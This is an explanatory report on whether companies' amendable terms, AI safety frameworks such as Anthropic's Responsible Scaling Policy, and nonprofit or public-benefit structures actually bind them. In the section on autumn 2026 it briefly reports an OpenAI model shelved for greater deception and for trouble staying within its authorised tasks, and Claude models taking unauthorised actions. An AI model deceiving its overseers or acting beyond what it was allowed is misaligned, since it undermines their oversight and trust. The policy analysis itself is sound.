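An amendment clause may not cover every kind of change. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a bank had used its right to change the terms of customer accounts to add compulsory arbitration, and announced this in leaflets enclosed with bills. The original contracts did not cover how to settle disputes, and a California appeals court held that the customers had not agreed in advance to terms on an entirely new subject. On that reasoning, a publisher could argue that a contract about using Facebook gave Meta no power to add a licence over the publisher's own website. The argument is weaker if the customer receives clear notice, has time to leave and stays anyway.

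Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a company's promise because the company kept too much freedom to change it. Lawyers call such a promise *illusory* because it doesn't bind the company. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a customer sued the video-rental chain for passing rental choices to Facebook without permission. Blockbuster tried to send the case to arbitration under its online terms. A federal court in Texas refused because Blockbuster could change those terms at any time, and nothing stopped it from applying a change to disputes that had already begun.

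In *Harris*, the doctrine helped a customer escape an obligation. Someone relying on a "will not train" clause wants to hold the company to it, and a ruling that the clause is illusory would make that impossible. Companies can also draft around the doctrine fairly easily. If a company gives notice of changes and exempts existing disputes, as many now do, courts will usually accept that it has bound itself for at least the notice period. Some courts, including California's, uphold even open-ended amendment clauses by reading into them a duty to use the power in good faith. VSCO's 30 days' notice would probably be enough to keep its promise from being illusory.

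### Data the company already holds

Contract law deals less with what happens to material collected under the old terms. The main American limit on this comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, had told customers that it would not sell, rent or lend their personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it started renting the information to marketers and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that breaking the promise was deceptive. In a separate charge, it alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair in itself, even though the new policy was accurate.

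Gateway settled in 2004. It agreed not to share the older information unless customers opted in, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The opt-in requirement became the FTC's standard position. The FTC made the same kind of charge against Facebook in 2011, after the company made public some profile information that users had been able to restrict. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

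These cases protect consumers' personal information, but a company can still change its practice for data it collects later if it is open about the change. Anthropic's 2025 change was closer to what these cases allow than Gateway's was, because the new terms applied to an old chat only if the user accepted them and then reopened the chat. The FTC has repeated its position, but the position is less settled than that suggests. Gateway and Facebook both settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory in either case, and a staff warning does not bind the agency or anyone else. Private individuals cannot sue under the federal statute that the FTC enforces.

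These protections largely do not cover publishers, because their articles are not consumer data and Meta did not already hold them under an earlier promise. Meta's terms still raised a similar problem for publishers. A newspaper's website may hold decades of articles, put online long before anyone asked for the right to crawl them, and a licence to crawl the site would have covered all of them from the day it took effect.

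### European limits

Under European law, the content of a change matters as well as whether the customer knew about it. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms says that a standard clause does not bind consumers if it creates a significant imbalance against them, contrary to good faith. The directive lists clauses that may be unfair, including those that let a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. The list makes an exception for open-ended contracts, which include those for most online accounts. In these contracts, a company may reserve the right to change the terms if it gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave.

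National courts have sometimes been stricter. In April 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down clauses under which Postbank treated a customer's silence for two months as consent to almost any change, because the bank could use that silence to rewrite the whole contract. A consumer in that position keeps the old contract, while an American customer who has received notice usually can't. But the ruling concerned a bank, and a narrower clause with specific reasons for change might survive.

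Data-protection law separately limits how a company can reuse personal data. In the EU, a company that collected data for one purpose can generally use it for another only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, the person consents or a law requires it. The company also needs a legal basis for the new use. It can't obtain consent just by rewriting its terms, because consent has to be specific and freely given. Many developers therefore rely on "legitimate interests", a basis that requires them to weigh their aims against people's rights but not to ask permission. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on European adults' public posts on this basis. Users could object, but Meta didn't need their agreement, so leaving its terms unchanged would not have kept their posts out of its models.

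Neither set of rules gives a newspaper company much protection, because the unfair-terms directive covers only consumers and data-protection law covers only information about people. Some countries, including Germany, also review standard terms between businesses, though less strictly. A 2019 EU regulation requires online platforms to give the businesses that use them at least 15 days' notice of new terms and forbids most retroactive changes, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it. Neither notice rule would have prevented Meta's change, since Meta published its terms more than 15 days before they took effect.

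Publishers in Europe therefore turned to competition law, which forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair trading conditions. Germany's competition authority had already used competition law against Meta, then called Facebook, in 2019, when it ordered the company to stop requiring users to let it combine data from other websites and apps with their accounts. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that competition authorities may consider breaches of data-protection rules in such cases. The EU also has special rules for the largest platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers". A Commission spokeswoman noted that Meta is one of them and must offer fair terms to businesses that use its social networks.

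Competition law can protect businesses where contract law doesn't, because "accept or leave" is no defence when customers have nowhere comparable to go. But the case is harder to prove. The authority must first define a market and show that the company dominates it, so the law would be of no use against VSCO or most AI start-ups. The process is also slow. According to the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms* (2026), gathering initial evidence will take until about January 2027, and the authority would have to set out formal objections and hear Meta's reply before finding a breach. It can impose interim measures in the meantime. The investigation covers Meta's existing terms as well as the revisions, which is useful for advertisers.

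A company can also avoid a ruling by withdrawing a change in time. Sweden's competition authority received five complaints about Meta's terms between October 19 and November 4. It closed the case on November 10 because Meta had paused the change and the Commission was handling similar complaints, Colliander reported. Meta had not responded to the Swedish complaints, and the authority took no position on whether the terms were lawful. It can reopen the case if Meta brings the terms back, and an affected company can sue in Sweden's Patent and Market Court.

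## What do safety frameworks commit developers to, and how have they been revised?

A safety framework usually has no second party, unlike the contract Meta had with its business customers, which a court could interpret. The developer writes and publishes the framework and can revise it without asking the people it should protect, although some recent laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Most frameworks consist of conditional rules. If a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer should have certain protections in place before it trains, uses or releases that model.

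Anthropic published an early and influential framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By July 2026, the company had issued nine versions, five of them that year. It keeps the old versions online, so outsiders can see how its commitments have changed.

### The promise to pause

In the first version, Anthropic sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level had its own safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones for later. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before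 reaching the next level.

The 2023 promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and only in consultation with governments. An example would be a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise but widened the exception. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could now trigger the exception by being careless, and Anthropic would judge whether that had happened. The executive summary of Anthropic's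 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and did not mention the exception.

Anthropic also relaxed its testing rules in version 2.0, partly because it had not fully followed the old ones. In a review published with the new text, it reported finishing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. The first version had also required tests to show that a model was short of a threshold by a safety margin of a factor of six in scale. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one field to establish that margin, and it replaced the requirement with an informal estimate. It judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most, and concluded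 that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies".

Two smaller changes followed in 2025, shortly before the rules for level 3 first applied. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. On May 14 it stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections. Anthropic had a technical argument for the May change, since the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a released model, not from a few employees stealing it. But a standard constrains a company only weakly if the company can redefine it a week before meeting it.

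The policy changed Anthropic's conduct in this period. To meet the level 3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and a model's answers and block dangerous content. It began using them in May 2025, although it wasn't certain that the new model had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic (2026), the burden on its operations was reasonable. The company had therefore never been in a situation where keeping its promise to pause would have been a heavy burden.

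### Why Anthropic dropped it

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no general duty to pause. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had given up its commitment to hold back new models when their development outpaced its safety measures. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In the introduction to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's main argument was that the danger to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, it said, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the promise before competition had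 forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Anthropic gave two further reasons in its announcement. First, it had expected thresholds to give a clear warning, but found that models could approach one without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and newer models had already overtaken the ones it tested. Second, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections for higher levels. RAND, a research institute, has a five-step scale for the security of model weights, and it considers the top step, protection against the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy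 to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, defended it by arguing that if a company must stop whenever it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, the staff who assess the model come under pressure not to find that it has. The evidence is often ambiguous enough to support either answer. A company that can admit to a high risk without automatically having to halt may assess its models more honestly.

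That same month, on February 10, Anthropic stated that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It also admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. This fits the argument above because it shows why staff might feel pressure, but it doesn't show that pressure decided the outcome.

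The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. There is some support for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where Anthropic's chief executive recalled that many of the thousands of candidates the company recruited had joined because it was known for some responsible practice (Amodei, 2026). A person who turned down another employer because of the pause commitment can't easily undo that decision.

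Critics can also point out that Anthropic made its promise despite foreseeing the difficulty. In its February announcement, it said it had recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped that governments would help by then. Competition is the main reason a developer would want to escape a promise to pause, so a promise that gives way to competition protects the public only when the developer would lose little by pausing.

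Anthropic did not breach the policy in contractual terms. The board had the power to amend it, the company had always called it a "living document", and it published the new text and its reasons. But in ordinary speech it is fair to call the change a "broken promise", since Anthropic had told the public what it would not do and then gave itself permission to do it. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to separate the assessment of risk from the decision to stop, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to abandon the duty to stop. The company could, for instance, have let outside reviewers decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

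### The text now in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has been in force since July 8, 2026. Anthropic updated the policy's web page on December 2 but still listed version 3.4 as current. It has updated the page before without amending the policy, as in March 2026, when it posted new rules on how employees can report breaches.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now combines several kinds of statement, and they bind the company to different degrees.

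| Part of the policy | What Anthropic undertakes | How it can depart from this |
|---|---|---|
| Company plans | To keep certain protections, whatever competitors do | By amending the policy; it also reserves the right to change "specifics" |
| Industry recommendations | To promote them and use them in planning | It makes no promise to follow them alone |
| Safety roadmap | To publish goals and report progress | By changing the goals |
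| Risk reports | To publish one every three to six months and keep to the protections described | By reporting the deviation |
| Commitments related to competitors | To delay development and deployment in two scenarios | By judging that neither scenario applies |

The difference between the company plans and the industry recommendations is largest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test Claude's behaviour systematically and improve its methods for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It could do all of this and still fall short of the recommendation.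 Anthropic acknowledges this, writing that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

The plan is firmer on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its level 3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. This is a full commitment, and an outside tester could partly check it. The table has no row for cyberattacks, although a model can do serious damage through them.

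The roadmap goals are, in Anthropic's words, "not hard commitments", though the company promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it can't meet it. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It had only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. It had earlier met an easier goal, which was only to launch some security research projects. Anthropic assesses its own progress on both kinds of goal.

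The rule on risk reports falls between a commitment and a description. When Anthropic describes a protection in a report, it must either keep its later practice "in line with this description" or record and disclose any notable departure. It can therefore stop using a protection without breaching the policy, as long as it reports the change, generally in the next report, which could be up to six months later. If the change is lasting, Anthropic "should make a strong attempt" to ensure it doesn't significantly increase the risk.

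Anthropic has promised to point out where it departed from an earlier description, whereas VSCO and OpenAI can change a practice and simply rewrite the privacy help page. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report and another on unreleased models. The reports must also include Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and Anthropic's trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve it themselves.

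### When the policy still requires a delay

Anthropic retained two promises to delay its work, both of which depend on what its competitors do. The promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.

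Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would not be far enough ahead for the first to apply, and the second would not apply because of the careless competitor. Yet this is the situation that worries the company most, according to its introduction. Under a third commitment, which applies more widely, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safety measure if it can do so at similar cost, but it "will not necessarily delay" its work in the meantime.

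Anthropic has revised its definition of "highly capable" twice since February. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a lower bar because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In version 3.4, a model can qualify in either of two ways. The first is that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress, with automation plausibly accounting for a substantial part of it.

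In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together increase effective scale ninefold. Fitting two such years into one would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic also specified in July that the second test isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays at the same rate or slows because other sources of progress are drying up. It reasoned that the trend might then continue without accelerating. This is a coherent way to define an intelligence explosion, but it means that Anthropic could rely heavily on AI to do its research without triggering either of its promises to delay.

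Other revisions have tightened parts of the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold now applies to models that can stand in for scarce world-leading specialists, which seems a higher bar than the old one of "significantly" helping a moderately well-funded team. But it now covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the old threshold covered only damage "far beyond" that.

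### Amendment and oversight

Under the amendment clause in Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. It doesn't have to give advance notice, whereas VSCO's photographers had 30 days' notice.

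Anthropic has added some checks on whether it follows its safety framework. Roughly once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees must receive each risk report in full. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received the full report, but they now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that as the company grew, some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

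Outside review of a risk report is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reasonable safety researcher could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Mowshowitz identified flexibility as the fundamental design principle of version 3.0, and the later amendments have not changed that.

### How the other frameworks compare

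The other leading developers also make allowances for what their competitors do, but put them in different places. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI can all revise their frameworks as readily as Anthropic has, so the date of each version matters.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to such harm and needs safeguards even during development. The company's leadership makes the decision on the advice of an internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would address it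 through its other policies.

The April 2025 version also introduced a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition makes the clause stricter than the footnote in Anthropic's version 2, which set no lower limit. But if the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that condition and still lower its own standard a long way.

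Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company prepares a case that the model is safe to release, and an internal body decides whether the case is adequate. In the February 2025 version, Google described some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might adopt them only if others adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position a year later. Google's wording drew less criticism, probably because Google had never promised to pause as plainly as Anthropic had.

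In Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, the definition of critical risk depends partly on what rivals' models can do. A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios, such as spreading a deadly engineered virus. Meta would then stop development if it couldn't reduce the risk. If a rival's model already made the scenario possible, the threshold would not apply, and Meta could continue without invoking an escape clause or announcing that it had done so.

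xAI's August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* contains some numerical limits. For example, xAI's models should answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests about biological and chemical weapons, and should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase like "strong argument". But a model could be dishonest 49 percent of the time and still meet the MASK limit, and xAI can replace the tests it uses.

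None of the five companies needs an outsider's approval to amend its framework. They differ mainly in what they must disclose when they use an exception. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to announce at least some departures, whereas Meta could get the same result as a departure by applying its definition.

### Two releases held back in autumn 2026

Developers have also been more cautious than their frameworks clearly required. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on September 28, citing The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in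 November.

It is doubtful whether OpenAI's framework required this. The April 2025 text set no separate threshold for deception. Deception could count indirectly, because OpenAI must judge whether the safeguards on a highly capable model would still work if the model were uncooperative. Jain referred to the company's standards for alignment, which OpenAI could have applied even if the framework had allowed the release.

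Anthropic announced its own measures on November 30, when Amodei published his essay. One is a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. The delayed model does not exist yet. The pause in releases is a separate measure. Several headlines conflated the measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) could suggest that a finished product was waiting six weeks for release. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) gives the fullest account of the scope.

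| Activity | What Anthropic did | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next frontier model | Delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited it | More testing |
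| Using a new frontier model to research better ones | Adopted a waiting period | 14 days after training ends |
| Smaller research projects | Continued them | None |
| Models already on sale | Kept them available | None |

Anthropic didn't name the models it was holding back. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the essay, and customers kept access to both. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a current pause in the general release of new advanced models.

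Amodei argued that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He conceded in a footnote that the smaller projects would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from developing and running models to alignment, security and monitoring, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Reassigning that many people is a sacrifice, and it is harder to fake than a delay.

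Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the relevant paragraph on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and was now using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after so public a statement, an employee would probably expose a sham. This is somewhat persuasive, because many people at Anthropic would know. But an employee would have nothing to expose if the delay was real and happened to suit the company's schedule. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem to expect much damage to the business. However, a share price less than two weeks after a stock market debut isn't strong evidence.

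### Did any document require Anthropic's pause?

Amodei called the measures "voluntary and unilateral". He also said that no security incident had prompted the delay in pretraining (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's management had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than the company had at the time. Version 3.4 of the policy did not contain that standard.

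The policy's promises to delay don't seem to have applied either. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, just before its stock market debut. Even if that part concerned automated AI research, the promises would apply only if one of the two competitor scenarios also held. Amodei's remark that American developers are only months apart suggests that Anthropic did not have clear evidence of a long lead. He also did not claim that every competitor could show that its models were safe.

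A better argument that the policy had some bearing on the pause in releases rests on Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones. If it couldn't do that for a new model, releasing the model would breach the plan. But the essay did not present the pause as a way of complying with the policy, and the promise would not cover classifiers against hacking.

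Since version 3.1, in April 2026, the policy has expressly confirmed that Anthropic may pause in cases where it has no duty to. The company added the sentence after readers asked for clarity, and noted that it had been free to do so all along. It used that freedom several times in 2026:

- Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months, as Amodei recalled in an October defence of the company's record that Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported.
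- After its models took unauthorised actions in incidents it disclosed in July, it suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it also stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks.
- OpenAI had already committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which made Anthropic the second leading developer to disclose such a step, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

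These cases are evidence that a developer may pause without a duty to do so, but they are weaker evidence about what it will do next time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes constrain its choices in ways outsiders can't see. A company can also end a voluntary pause without amending its policy. If Anthropic started pretraining on January 2 without having improved its security, it would contradict Amodei's essay but not the policy.

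Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to "formalize" these steps over time. He also promised more broadly, in parentheses, that "we would stop" if the company ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This resembles the promise of 2023, except that the condition is now Anthropic's belief about AI in general instead of a test result for a particular model. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to research better ones, which is as far as he thinks the company can go alone, and he recommends that legislation require more than 60.

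## Does a nonprofit or public benefit structure hold a company to its mission?

Anthropic's board can rewrite the company's safety framework, so it matters who chooses the directors and what the law requires of them. OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of its board. Both arrangements give real power to a few people. Each company's stated mission is to benefit humanity, but very few people can go to court if the company abandons it.

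### Who can enforce a purpose

A charity has no owners who could sue when its directors misuse its money, and its beneficiaries are often too many to name. American law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to the state attorney general. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the charity itself, its directors and officers, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises can also sue for breach of a charitable trust. Members of the public cannot sue just because they care about the charity's purpose. It is less certain whether donors can sue. Courts traditionally gave them no say after they had given the money, but some now let a donor enforce the terms of a gift.

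The duty is fairly strict. A charity's directors must use its assets for the purposes in its founding documents and can't weigh those purposes against anyone's profit. But an attorney general enforcing it has limited staff, chooses which cases to bring and may prefer to settle.

A public benefit corporation, unlike a nonprofit, has shareholders, and under the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only they can enforce its purpose. The directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter, but the statute doesn't rank these. A court must accept the directors' decision if it was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In a close case, a careful board could pass this test whether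 it chose revenue or caution.

Shareholders who want to sue over the balance must together own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, so a group would need about 22,500 of them. A pension fund could easily meet that threshold. A Claude user or a cyberattack victim without shares could not sue on this ground, because directors owe no duty to anyone merely for having an interest in the public benefit. By default, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty, so directors will seldom have to pay damages for one.

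| | Charity | Delaware public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | Use the assets for the charitable purpose | Balance profit, the interests of affected people and the stated benefit |
| Who can sue | Mainly the attorney general | Shareholders who meet the ownership threshold |
| Who lacks standing | The public and, in many cases, donors | Customers, the public and smaller shareholders |
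| How the purpose can change | Usually under the attorney general's or a court's supervision | The board and a majority of the voting shares amend the charter, unless it requires more |

The last row reflects a change in Delaware law. Until 2020, a company needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to give up its public benefit status, but it now needs only a majority unless its charter requires more.

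Anthropic has described the directors' duty in two ways. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, says the company is "required to balance" the three interests. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's earlier explanation of its structure, says Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance them. The statute supports the first description, but because the test is lenient, the second is a better guide to what would happen in court.

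The public benefit form still protects directors who put the mission first, though it does little to make other directors do so. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, he offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

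### OpenAI's purpose and its Charter

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Under its certificate of incorporation, its purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would seek to open source it "when applicable". The certificate also ruled out organising the nonprofit for anyone's private gain. An attorney general could enforce this text, but "when applicable" left OpenAI to decide what to publish.

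In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which was a statement of principles on its website, not a corporate charter. It gave OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI suggested a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

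This commitment is conditional, and OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close enough to success. OpenAI has never announced that anyone met the condition, although other companies that emphasise safety now compete with it closely.

OpenAI's nonprofit couldn't raise enough in donations to pay for the computing power it wanted. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm whose first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. OpenAI announced that investors and employees had signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their financial returns. These agreements gave OpenAI a contractual defence if investors objected to it putting the Charter ahead of profit, but they gave nobody outside the company a right to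 make it do so.

In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had prompted the dismissal, so the episode did not directly test whether the board could hold the company to its mission. But the directors had clear legal authority to replace the chief executive, and they still could not make their decision last once staff and investors opposed it.

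### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan. Former employees and academics, who had no standing to sue, wrote to the two officials asking them to stop it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and in October the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead.

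The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the resulting public benefit corporation. The attorneys general attached conditions to their consent, including these:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove any of them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation, can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.
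- OpenAI must give notice of significant changes to its governance.

The second condition suspends the balancing test for decisions where safety and revenue are most likely to conflict, which gives OpenAI's directors a stricter duty on those decisions than the Delaware statute alone imposes.

California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed, and Delaware's are conditions of its attorney general's formal statement of no objection. Either state's attorney general can act if OpenAI breaks the terms, but a ChatGPT user cannot. The attorneys general can also agree to loosen the terms. In June, a critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement should its structure prevent it from selling shares at a reasonable price. Whoever holds the two elected offices at that point could refuse, or could agree without anyone else's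 consent.

The foundation's independence from the company is also limited, because many of its directors sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have given out grants. But she said that for people in both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also gains when the company's value rises, since its charitable money comes from its stake in the company.

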